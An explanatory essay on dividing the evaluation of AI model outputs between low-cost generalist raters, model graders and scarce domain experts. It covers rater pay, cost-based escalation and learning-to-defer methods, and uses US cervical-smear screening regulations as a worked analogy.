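# Dividing oversight work between cheap generalist raters and scarce domain experts

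## Generalist raters, domain experts and the decision to escalate

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, use people and programs to judge what those models produce. Labs use some of these judgements in training, which adjusts the model towards answers that raters scored highly or preferred. They use others to measure whether a new version is better than the last at a task such as reading contracts. They also use judgements to find dangerous failures, such as a chatbot recommending a lethal combination of drugs, before users encounter them.

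Generalist raters cost less than domain experts, but they cannot always judge well. Chip Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that almost anyone can spot a mistake in a first-grader's arithmetic, but very few people can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics. Fluent writing is also harder to judge. Anyone can reject a gibberish summary of a book, but a rater may have to read the book to check a coherent one.

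### Who does the judging, and what it costs

A generalist rater judges outputs at low cost and has no specialist training in their subject. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters in the United States work on Google's AI products, started generalists at $16 an hour in 2025. It paid $20 or more to "super raters", who do the same kind of work but usually hold a master's or doctoral degree. In a survey that the raters ran and the Alphabet Workers Union published, pay was $16.00 to $19.57 for generalists and $20 to $30 for super raters. A super rater can still be a generalist on a given question, as when someone with a doctorate in history judges an answer about insulin.

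Actual earnings can be lower than these rates. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a rater on $15 an hour who did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months, or about $11 an hour overall. Pay outside rich countries has been lower still. Fraizer cites a 2023 *Time* investigation that found that OpenAI's Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour.

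A domain expert is a person whose training and practice qualify them to judge items in a particular field. Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI labs, gave its average rate as $86 an hour in January 2026, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills.'* By October the reported average was $110, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, where $400 is the top of the range for those attorneys. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports hourly rates of $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, and says experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform.

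Advertised pay for physicians varies widely. Outlier AI's January 2026 listing, *Radiologists Needed for AI Training*, offered up to $120 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the platforms' public job boards, found on 4 December 2026 that the median advertised rate for medicine and nursing ran from $37 at one platform to $180 at another. Advertised rates do not show how many paid hours anyone gets. Still, an hour of a well-paid physician's time costs roughly eleven times as much as an hour of a generalist's. Google and xAI have both changed who rates their specialist answers.

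The remaining option is a model grader, an AI model that scores outputs in place of a human rater and whose cost is the computing it uses. Huyen calls model graders much cheaper than human evaluators, but the cost grows with use. A lab that has a model write an answer and then grade it on three separate criteria makes four calls to the model instead of one. Model graders also make characteristic mistakes. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50. A grader with that bias would approve the long, confident, wrong medical answers that a lab most wants to catch.

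Some outputs need no judge. For example, a program can run a piece of code and check the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends such fixed checks wherever possible, then model graders, with people used sparingly. It also says that careful human studies need experts in fields such as law, finance and healthcare.

### One example, and the terms it needs

Suppose a lab has 10,000 answers from a medical chatbot and an expert budget that covers 500 physician reviews. A first-pass rater, either a generalist or a model grader, reads all 10,000 answers and marks each one acceptable or faulty. Escalation means passing an answer from the first-pass rater to a physician. It is called deferral when an algorithm decides whether to escalate by comparing its own likely error with the physician's, a comparison it can learn from past cases. Adjudication is the narrower case in which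 two generalists have rated the same answer and disagree, and a physician settles it.

Now suppose the chatbot gives the wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller in a clear, well-organised paragraph. The generalist notices nothing odd and accepts the answer, so no physician reads it. This is a missed error, a faulty item that the first-pass rater accepts instead of escalating. The lab can't find missed errors by studying only the escalated answers. To estimate how many there are, it needs a physician to review an audit sample, which is a set of answers drawn at random, including ones that nobody flagged.

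To score its raters, the lab has to treat somebody's verdict as correct. This verdict, called the reference label, usually comes from one expert or a panel.

### The basic rule

Write *g* for the probability that the generalist is wrong about an answer, *f* for the probability that the physician is wrong about it, *L* for the cost of a wrong verdict and *c* for the price of the physician's review. If the lab keeps the generalist's verdict, it expects to lose *g* × *L*. If it escalates, it expects to lose *f* × *L* and also pays *c*. Escalation is cheaper when *f* × *L* + *c* is less than *g* × *L*, or, rearranged, when

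(*g* − *f*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs a lab $400 and a physician's review costs $50, which buys about 17 minutes at $180 an hour. If the generalist has a 0.30 chance of error on an answer and the physician has a 0.05 chance, escalating reduces the expected cost of errors by 0.25 × $400 = $100. This is twice the price of the review, so the lab should escalate. If the generalist's chance of error is only 0.10, the reduction is 0.05 × $400 = $20, and the lab should keep the generalist's verdict even though the physician is more reliable. The lab breaks even when the two chances of error differ by 0.125.

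Difficulty alone is therefore a poor reason to escalate. If an answer is so obscure that the generalist errs with probability 0.40 and the physician with probability 0.38, the physician's review gains $8. An answer that looks easy can warrant a physician's review if a mistake would be grave. With the same error probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, but an error costing $4,000, the gain is $200. Using a single figure *L* is also a simplification, because accepting a dangerous answer usually costs more than rejecting a sound one. A lab that can distinguish the two risks should assign each its own cost.

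*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) sets out a more general version, in which an algorithm handles some cases alone and people divide their effort over the rest. Human error depends on how much effort goes into a case, so the choice also includes whether to give a case five minutes or thirty. The paper also notes that people who can see the algorithm's prediction may work it into their own judgement, which changes their error rate. This matters for any two-stage system. For example, a physician who sees that the first-pass rater marked an answer "acceptable" may not err at the same rate as one who reads the answer without seeing that rating.

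### When the budget is fixed

The rule as stated assumes that the lab can buy as many reviews as pass the test. The lab in the example has 500. Suppose its 10,000 answers fall into four groups, with invented figures:

| Kind of answer | Number | Generalist's error | Physician's error | Cost of an error | Gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses and interactions | 200 | 0.30 | 0.05 | $800 | $200 |
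| Symptoms that may be urgent | 600 | 0.30 | 0.05 | $400 | $100 |
| Managing a chronic condition | 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.05 | $400 | $60 |
| Diet, sleep and exercise | 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | $400 | $20 |

At $50 a review, every answer in the top three rows is worth escalating, which would take 2,000 reviews and cost $100,000. If the lab can afford only 500, it should escalate the answers with the largest gains first, which covers all 200 answers on doses and 300 of the 600 on urgent symptoms. The last of these reviews yields a gain of $100, so $100 becomes the cut-off and replaces $50 as the effective price of a review. This is because a physician who reviews an answer about a chronic condition, for a gain of $60, could have reviewed one about urgent symptoms, for a gain of $100.

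Economists call such a figure a shadow price. It depends on the budget. With 1,000 reviews, the cut-off would fall to $60. With more than 2,000, it would stop at $50, because reviewing each remaining answer would gain only $20 and the lab would do better to keep the money.

In this example, 500 reviews cost $25,000 and avoid $70,000 of expected loss if the lab uses the ranking to choose which answers to review. Reviewing answers picked at random would avoid only about $16,600, less than the reviews cost. But to rank its answers, the lab needs the error rates in the table, which it does not know at the start. A physician has to measure them, and the lab must pay for those hours from the same budget.

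### Four uses of an expert hour

So far the physician has done one job, deciding hard cases one at a time, which includes both escalation and adjudication. The benefit is easy to see, but it is limited to the answer under review unless the lab uses the physician's verdict to train or correct someone else.

Checking a random sample is less satisfying because most of the answers will be fine. Suppose physicians judge 100 answers drawn at random from the 10,000 and find six faulty ones that the first-pass rater had accepted. The best estimate is 600 missed errors in the whole set, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 280 to 1,250. The review corrects only six answers, but it gives the lab an error rate to put into the rule. The escalated answers can't supply that rate because they are the ones somebody already doubted.

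An expert can also write the standard that others apply. This is usually a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each, which a generalist or a model grader uses to score answers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing the bar exam for lawyers, and notes that the same guides are used to teach models and to evaluate them. Writing a rubric can be worth far more than reviewing individual answers. If two hours of a physician's time produce a rubric that lowers the generalists' error from 0.20 to 0.15 on the 1,200 answers about chronic conditions, the gain is $24,000. Spending those two hours on individual reviews would cover about seven answers and gain about $700 at the cut-off.

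The lab has to check whether a rubric lowers the error that much, and a mistake in the standard affects as many judgments as an improvement does. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One of its researchers then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%. Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. It also advises labs to compare model graders closely with human experts before relying on the graders, which takes more expert time.

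The remaining use is to search for failures that nobody has flagged. Random samples are bad at finding rare ones. If 10 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous, an audit sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and if the lab spent all 500 reviews on random answers, it would still miss all ten about 60% of the time. A physician can do better by asking the chatbot about the drug pairs, pregnancies and kidney conditions where a plausible answer is most likely to do harm. This is called red-teaming, and AITraining.jobs puts its median advertised pay at $90 an hour for roles open to US residents. Finding five dangerous answers this way gives the lab five problems to fix, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet one.

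### Experts disagree with one another

All of this assumes that the physician's verdict has an error of 0.05, which evidence from medicine suggests is too low. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The study also cites work on breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance, but only 48% on borderline abnormalities.

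Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts was specific to the particular case. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a few careless or severe graders do not explain the disagreement. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on borderline ones, although part of that pattern is built in, because the study used the same votes to measure an answer's quality. The study's best model for predicting the splits, which used features such as answer length, performed poorly, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

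The less reliable the expert, the fewer cases are worth escalating. If each case has a right answer and two physicians err independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 22.5% implies that each is wrong about 13% of the time. Raising the expert's error rate from 5% to 13% cuts the gain from escalating an answer about urgent symptoms from $100 to $68. For an answer about chronic conditions, the gain falls from $60 to $28, which is less than the price of a review. These figures are rough, because HealthBench physicians judged single criteria and not whole answers. The generalist's error rate also becomes doubtful, because a lab that measures it against one physician's labels counts some of the physician's mistakes as the generalist's.

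Under the same assumptions, the majority of three physicians would be wrong about 5% of the time, which brings the error rate back to the original figure. But the panel would triple the cost to $150, more than the $100 worth spending on a typical answer about urgent symptoms. Sometimes it is better to fix the case. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Missing context explained only about 3% of the total variation, so better cases would leave most disagreements unresolved, but adding a patient's age and current medicines to a question costs far less than hiring two more physicians.

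## Learning to defer to an expert

The basic rule for escalation requires two error rates for each item, the first-pass rater's and the expert's. Sorting chatbot answers into four groups gives only rough averages of these rates. If the first-pass rater is a program, it can learn from past cases to estimate both rates for each item. The program is usually a classifier, which sorts items into a fixed set of classes, such as "acceptable" and "faulty", and gives each class a probability.

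### Chow's rule and what it wastes

The older approach estimates only the classifier's error. In 1970 C. K. Chow published the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount *c* for declining. If the most probable class has probability *p*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the classifier should decline whenever *p* is at most 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, it answers only when *p* is above 0.8.

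As Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule depends only on which side of the threshold *p* falls, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This helps because neural networks can report unreliable probabilities. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a user who has plotted accuracy against the share of items declined can also quickly pick a new threshold when the penalty for declining changes.

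But Chow's rule assumes that declining costs the same for every item, while the cost of handing an item to an expert depends on how likely the expert is to get that item wrong. Suppose that asking a physician costs 0.05 and that physicians err on 15% of answers overall. Declining then costs 0.20 on average, so the threshold is 0.80. On an answer about a rarely studied drug, the classifier might have a 0.55 chance of being right and the physician 0.50. Under Chow's rule, the lab escalates this answer and pays for a verdict that is slightly less likely to be right. On another answer, the classifier might have a 0.85 chance and the physician 0.99. Here the lab keeps the classifier's verdict, although escalating would cut the expected cost from 0.15 to 0.06.

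### Putting the expert into the loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system on examples that each contain an item *x*, the right answer *y* and the expert's answer *m*. The system has a classifier *h*, which picks a class for each item, and a rejector *r*, which outputs 0 to keep the classifier's answer or 1 to defer to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag treat the expert's answer as a random variable *M* because the same expert may answer similar items differently and may know things that *x* leaves out, such as a patient's history.

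The loss on one item is

(1 − *r*(*x*)) × [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × ([*m* ≠ *y*] + *c*(*x*)),

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of asking. Since *r*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, only one half of the sum ever counts. The system pays for the classifier's mistake if it keeps the item, and for the expert's mistake and time if it defers. The aim is to make the average of this loss as small as possible.

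The best decision for each item follows directly. Let *p* again be the probability of the classifier's top class, and let *q* be the chance that the expert is right on this item. Keeping the item costs 1 − *p* on average, and deferring costs 1 − *q* + *c*. The system should therefore defer when

*q* − *c* > *p*.

This is the basic rule with everything divided by the cost of a wrong verdict.

| Answer | Classifier right (*p*) | Expert right (*q*) | Cost of asking (*c*) | Expected loss if kept | Expected loss if deferred | Decision |
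|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common drug interaction | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Defer |
| Same answer, costlier expert | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Keep |
| Rarely studied drug | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Keep |

The answer about the rarely studied drug stays with the classifier even if the expert works for nothing.

### Training with "defer" as one more class

Nobody knows *p* and *q* in advance, so the system has to learn them, but the loss above is poorly suited to training. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually changes no decision, so the loss stays the same and doesn't indicate which adjustments would help. The usual remedy is to train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the real one.

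Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as an extra class. A network that sorts items into ten classes gets eleven outputs, which a standard formula (the softmax) turns into positive shares that add up to 1. The surrogate loss on one item is

−log(share of the right class) − [*m* = *y*] × log(share of "defer").

The first term shrinks as the network gives the right class a larger share. The second shrinks as "defer" gets a larger share, but it counts only on items that the expert got right. On those items, a larger share for the right class leaves less for "defer", and vice versa, because the shares add up to a fixed total. On the rest, only the first term counts, so training is ordinary. After training, the system defers whenever "defer" has the largest share.

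Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function. At the surrogate's minimum, each class has a share equal to its true probability divided by 1 + *q*, and "defer" has a share of *q* divided by 1 + *q*. The divisor is the same for every share, so "defer" has the largest share when *q* is larger than *p*. Suppose there are two classes and asking costs nothing. For the common drug interaction, the classes get shares of 0.38 and 0.16 and "defer" gets 0.46, so the physician decides. For the rarely studied drug, the classes get 0.37 and 0.30 and "defer" gets 0.33, so the classifier's answer stands. A more general version of the surrogate handles the cost of asking.

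Training with an inconsistent surrogate loss can produce a model that never defers. Mozannar and Sontag also tested a loss that they adapted from 2018 work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel. The model they trained with it on a set of photographs learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training examples fell towards zero while the expert's did not change.

Consistency guarantees less when the model is limited. Suppose there are two groups of items, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary between classes. Training the classifier alone fits it to both groups, and it may end up fitting neither. It would do better to fit only the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Joint training of *h* and *r* makes this possible, helped by a setting that reduces the weight of items the expert gets right. In 200 simulated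 runs of this kind, joint training beat separately trained models by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06).

### What the experiments found

Mozannar and Sontag mainly compared joint training with a two-model method, which trains a classifier, trains another model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compares the two models' confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they simulated experts who were perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. Joint training scored 1.01 points higher on average. The advantage was much larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five categories, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy and the two-model method reached 62.33%.

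In another test, the expert's answers came from real annotators' labels and were right 95.22% of the time. Only some of the training images had expert labels, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict the expert's errors and used its predictions to fill in the rest. Their system reached 96.29% accuracy, against 95.09% for the two-model method, which did slightly worse than the expert alone. But their system sent 48% of the images to the expert, while the two-model method sent only 21%. The test treated expert reviews as free. At the prices in the chatbot example, the 28 extra reviews per 100 items would cost $1,400 and prevent about $480 worth of errors.

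The chest X-ray tests are the most relevant to Chow's rule. Mozannar and Sontag used CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 images, and simulated radiologists who were usually more accurate on patients with support devices such as pacemakers. To make each method defer the same share of images, they ranked the images by the "defer" output minus the highest class output and deferred those at the top. A lab with a fixed expert budget could do the same. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that the system ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With a simulated radiologist who was perfect on patients with devices and 70% accurate on the others, joint training's best score was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the two-model method's best, depending on the condition.

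Chow's approach, which sets a threshold on the classifier's confidence alone, did worst, trailing joint training by roughly twice as much as the two-model method did. The exception was with a simulated radiologist who was equally accurate on every image, where the threshold did as well as the two-model method. Modelling the expert helps when the expert's accuracy varies from image to image, so a lab should measure that variation in its physicians before building anything more complex than a threshold.

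In a test on 24,783 tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. The simulated expert's gap was only 0.03, but the gap grew to 0.449 when the two-model method combined them. Joint training did not do significantly better. A lab that defers to a fair expert therefore still has to check the combined system for bias.

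### CoDoC: deferral in medical screening

Joint training requires access to the classifier, which hospitals often lack because regulatory and commercial restrictions keep diagnostic software locked. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, the preprint of a 2023 *Nature Medicine* paper, present CoDoC, a system that leaves the diagnostic program unchanged. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that CoDoC learns from three entries for each past case: the program's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true result, established by biopsy or other follow-up. CoDoC needs no images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it.

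CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the program and the clinician are right at each score, and smooths the estimates so that a few cases cannot change them much. It then finds the range of scores where the clinician does better, typically in the middle, and defers new cases in that range to the clinician. A hospital can set how much weight to give missed disease relative to false alarms.

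The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle the case. When deferring to this process, CoDoC detected 68.3% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for the readers alone. It correctly cleared 96.9% of the women without cancer, compared with 96.1% for the readers alone. Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The preprint's abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the reduction is about a fifth based on the percentages in its results table.

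On mammograms from a New York hospital, CoDoC detected 96.7% of cancers, the same as a single radiologist. It also raised the share of healthy women cleared from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer readings. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the detection rate is uncertain.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening, using chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka that five commercial programs had scored. CoDoC raised the share of people correctly cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the programs but brought no improvement for the two strongest. To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers let the system use up to ten ranges of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves. Because the system had already seen the test cases, its result was an upper limit rather than a fair estimate, and it was barely above the programs'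 own performance. A lab could run this check on recorded verdicts from its model grader and its physicians before it pays for more physician time.

The check covers only deferral based on the program's score. In the British data, the program was significantly worse than the human reader at clearing healthy women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women without using their age, which recovered much of the loss, but it still did not outperform the reader. A rule that used age might send all women over 70 to a reader.

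All of these tests used past records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". The preprint assumes that the clinician and the program read each case independently. In a working clinic, the clinician would mainly see cases in CoDoC's doubtful range, would know why they had been sent, and might read them differently.

### Few expert labels and several experts

A deferral system has to learn where the expert goes wrong, which takes expert hours. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, compare joint training with a staged approach, which first trains the classifier on plentiful data without expert answers and then trains only the rejector on the few expert answers. They prove that the worst-case loss from staging is at least 1/(*d* + 1) and at most *e*/*d*, where *d* and *e* measure how complicated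 a pattern the classifier and the rejector can represent. This loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible, which suggests that a lab with a large model grader can add deferral afterwards without losing much. Charusaie and colleagues also design a method that chooses which items the expert should label to find the boundary between what the expert gets right and wrong.

With several experts, the rejector also has to choose whom to ask. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) addresses the common case in which a few experts are the best choice for most items, which can leave little evidence about the others. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers experts whose availability and reliability change. Its system gets feedback only on the choice it made, so sending a question to a cardiologist provides no information about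 how a pharmacist would have done. It therefore occasionally chooses at random among the available options. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper bound on average excess loss per item falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of items, so reducing the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many items, which is slow for a lab limited to 500 reviews.

Always choosing the best expert would also overload that person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that gives each expert a workload limit and assigns cases using error rates estimated beforehand. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns the experts' abilities as they work and keeps each expert within a long-run limit. When items wait in a queue, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the burden of asking an expert also changes with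 the state of the queue.

### Tired experts and changing experts

Most deferral methods assume an expert is equally reliable all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. In their model, each deferral adds one to the expert's workload. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. After the warm-up, each case sent to the expert makes later verdicts worse, so the system can't decide each case separately. Their method, FALCON, learns by trial and error to plan a session of 100 or 200 images, within upper and lower limits on the expert's share of cases.

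FALCON generally beat four earlier methods on four image collections, whatever share of images went to the expert. But Zhang and colleagues simulated the fatigue and made it severe. On one collection, the expert's accuracy peaked at 80–100% and declined towards 40–50%, well below the classifier's 65%. Measured declines can be smaller. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients' mammograms in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. This rate differs from accuracy, but an 11-point fall would still change many deferral decisions.

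Mou and colleagues keep the rule *q* > *p* but let *q* depend on time, without assuming a particular fatigue curve. One version of their system has a separate "defer" output for each step of a session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps and takes as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. A system that ignored time scored 90.38%, 91.51% and 93.93%, and the recurrent version scored 93.70%, 93.66% and 94.84%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest was within the noise.

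On chest X-rays, the recurrent version raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for a simulated radiologist. The researchers took the pattern of decline from a real fatigue study but exaggerated it to tell the methods apart, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

In the CIFAR-10 test, withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the recurrent version's score by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, so a lab could get much of it by measuring its physicians' accuracy by hour and scheduling reviews accordingly. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but once the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it receives no evidence that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional item to find out.

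### When the first-pass rater is a person

A generalist reports only a verdict and perhaps how sure they feel, not a probability for every class. The rule still holds, but the lab has to estimate *p* for each kind of answer by comparing a sample of the generalist's verdicts with reference labels. Joint training is no longer possible, because minimizing a surrogate loss cannot adjust a person's judgments.

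A method like CoDoC could still work if the generalist's stated confidence replaced the program's score. But one rater's "7 out of 10" may be another's "9 out of 10", so each rater would need a separate curve. At a few hundred checked cases each, 50 raters would require well over 10,000 reference labels, and the lab in the example can afford only 500 physician reviews. Pooling the raters would require fewer reviews, but it would treat cautious and overconfident raters alike. If the raters decide for themselves when to defer, they are applying Chow's rule informally. They may sense their own doubt, but they have little idea whether a physician would do better.

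Generalists' accuracy also changes over time. In the CIFAR-10 annotation data, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. Their method assumes that the classifier stays constant while the expert changes. When a human does the first pass, *p* and *q* both change, so a lab would have to track both generalists and physicians throughout their shifts.

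A generalist's first pass also costs money, even on items that are certain to go to an expert. In the chatbot example, all 200 answers about drug doses and interactions went to physicians, so the lab paid generalists for verdicts it did not use. If a program can recognise such answers by their topic, the lab should send them straight to a physician.

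## Cervical smear screening under US law

In US cervical screening, technicians examine the slides first, and a federal regulation specifies which ones a doctor must also see. To make a cervical smear, or Pap smear, a doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician with accredited training in this work, searches the slide for cells that are cancerous or might become so. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue, then examines the suspicious slides.

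Cytotechnologists know far more about smears than a generalist rater knows about medicine, but the division of work is the same. They see every slide, while the pathologist sees only a few. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports on a Montreal laboratory where about 3% of routine smears were abnormal.

### Payment by the slide

In 1988 California law barred laboratories from asking a cytotechnologist to read more than 75 slides a day, but cytotechnologists could volunteer to read more, and did because many laboratories paid by the slide. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reported an estimate that 150 cytotechnologists around Los Angeles held two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day. Reading 250 slides in twelve hours leaves less than three minutes for each. About a fifth of the state's cytotechnologist jobs were vacant.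 The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reported that some laboratories charged as little as $1 a smear to attract other business from doctors. Payment by the slide rewarded speed, and a missed abnormality looked the same as a correct negative until the woman became ill.

In November and December 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* published two articles blaming laboratories' errors on heavy workloads, missing quality control and poorly educated staff (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program*, 2009). Congress held hearings in the spring of 1988 and passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) that year. The detailed rules followed in 1992.

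Between 1992 and 1994, federal regulators closed ten cytology laboratories as threats to public health. These were less than 1% of certified laboratories, according to the CDC's 1997 report *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*. A Rhode Island hospital voluntarily closed its laboratory in 1993 after inspectors found serious faults, and began a review of almost 30,000 smears. The original result was correct in 99.4% of cases.

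That figure can hide a high rate of missed abnormal slides, because most smears are normal. CDC gives the example of a laboratory that reads 1,000 slides, finds 20 abnormal ones and misses another 5. The laboratory is right on 99.5% of its slides but misses 20% of the abnormal ones, and CDC suggests investigating any laboratory with a miss rate above 20%. An AI lab whose model rarely gives dangerous answers has the same problem if it scores its raters by overall accuracy.

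### What each rule is for

The rules are in section 493.1274 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Analytic Systems*, in the government's online edition (the eCFR), gives the text in force in August 2026. A "technical supervisor" here is a pathologist with the qualifications the regulation requires.

| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A technical supervisor confirms every smear read as reactive or abnormal | False alarms, and lesions that the cytotechnologist saw but graded wrongly |
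| A second person re-reads at least 10% of the cases read as negative, before the laboratory reports them | Missed errors |
| Nobody screens more than 100 slides in 24 hours, across all workplaces, or reads 100 in less than eight hours | Haste, fatigue and second jobs |
| The technical supervisor sets each screener's own limit and reassesses it at least every six months | Treating 100 as a target for everyone |
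| After a high-grade or cancerous result, the laboratory reviews the patient's available negative smears from the past five years | Old errors that could affect her current care |
| The laboratory compares serious findings with available biopsy results | Errors that the pathologist made or confirmed |
| The laboratory compares each screener's record with its overall figures | A weak screener hidden by a good average |

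Under the first rule, cytotechnologists must send a slide to a pathologist if it falls into any category on a list, which includes even benign reactive changes. They only have to recognise the category, whereas a rater deciding when to defer must guess whether an expert would do better. The rule can't catch abnormalities that cytotechnologists miss, so the law adds the 10% re-read.

A cytology supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist may re-read the slides instead of a pathologist. This saves expert time, but the checker may tend to miss the same things as the person being checked. The requirement does not apply where pathologists do all the screening themselves.

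The first national proficiency test under CLIA makes that exemption look generous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Doctors Defend Know-How*, 9% of cytotechnologists failed. Among physicians, 13% of those who normally work with a cytotechnologist failed, compared with 41% of those who read smears alone. Cytotechnologists were scored differently from physicians, so their failure rate is not directly comparable with the physicians' rates. Physicians who worked with cytotechnologists could also take the test on slides that a cytotechnologist had already searched. Even so, the gap between the two groups of physicians suggests that finding a few abnormal cells on a crowded slide is a separate skill from diagnosing them. An AI lab should not assume that its physicians would do the first pass better than trained raters.

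### What a 10% re-read can find

Suppose a laboratory has read 10,000 slides as negative and 50 of them are abnormal. A random re-read of 1,000 slides will include about 5 of the 50. A re-reader with a sensitivity of 80%, who recognises 80% of the abnormal slides they see, will find 4. The laboratory corrects those 4 results and reports the other 46 as negative.

The four slides also give a rough estimate of the miss rate. The re-reader sees a tenth of the slides and catches four-fifths of the abnormal ones, so each abnormal slide found stands for 12.5 in the full set, and finding 4 implies 50. But with 50 missed slides, the re-reader could easily find only 1 or as many as 8 by chance, and finding 4 is consistent with anywhere from about 14 to 128 missed slides. If the laboratory found 200 abnormal slides on the first pass, in line with CDC's example, its miss rate could be anywhere from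 about 6% to 39%. CDC puts the lowest achievable rate at 5%, so this audit could not distinguish an excellent laboratory from one that needs investigating.

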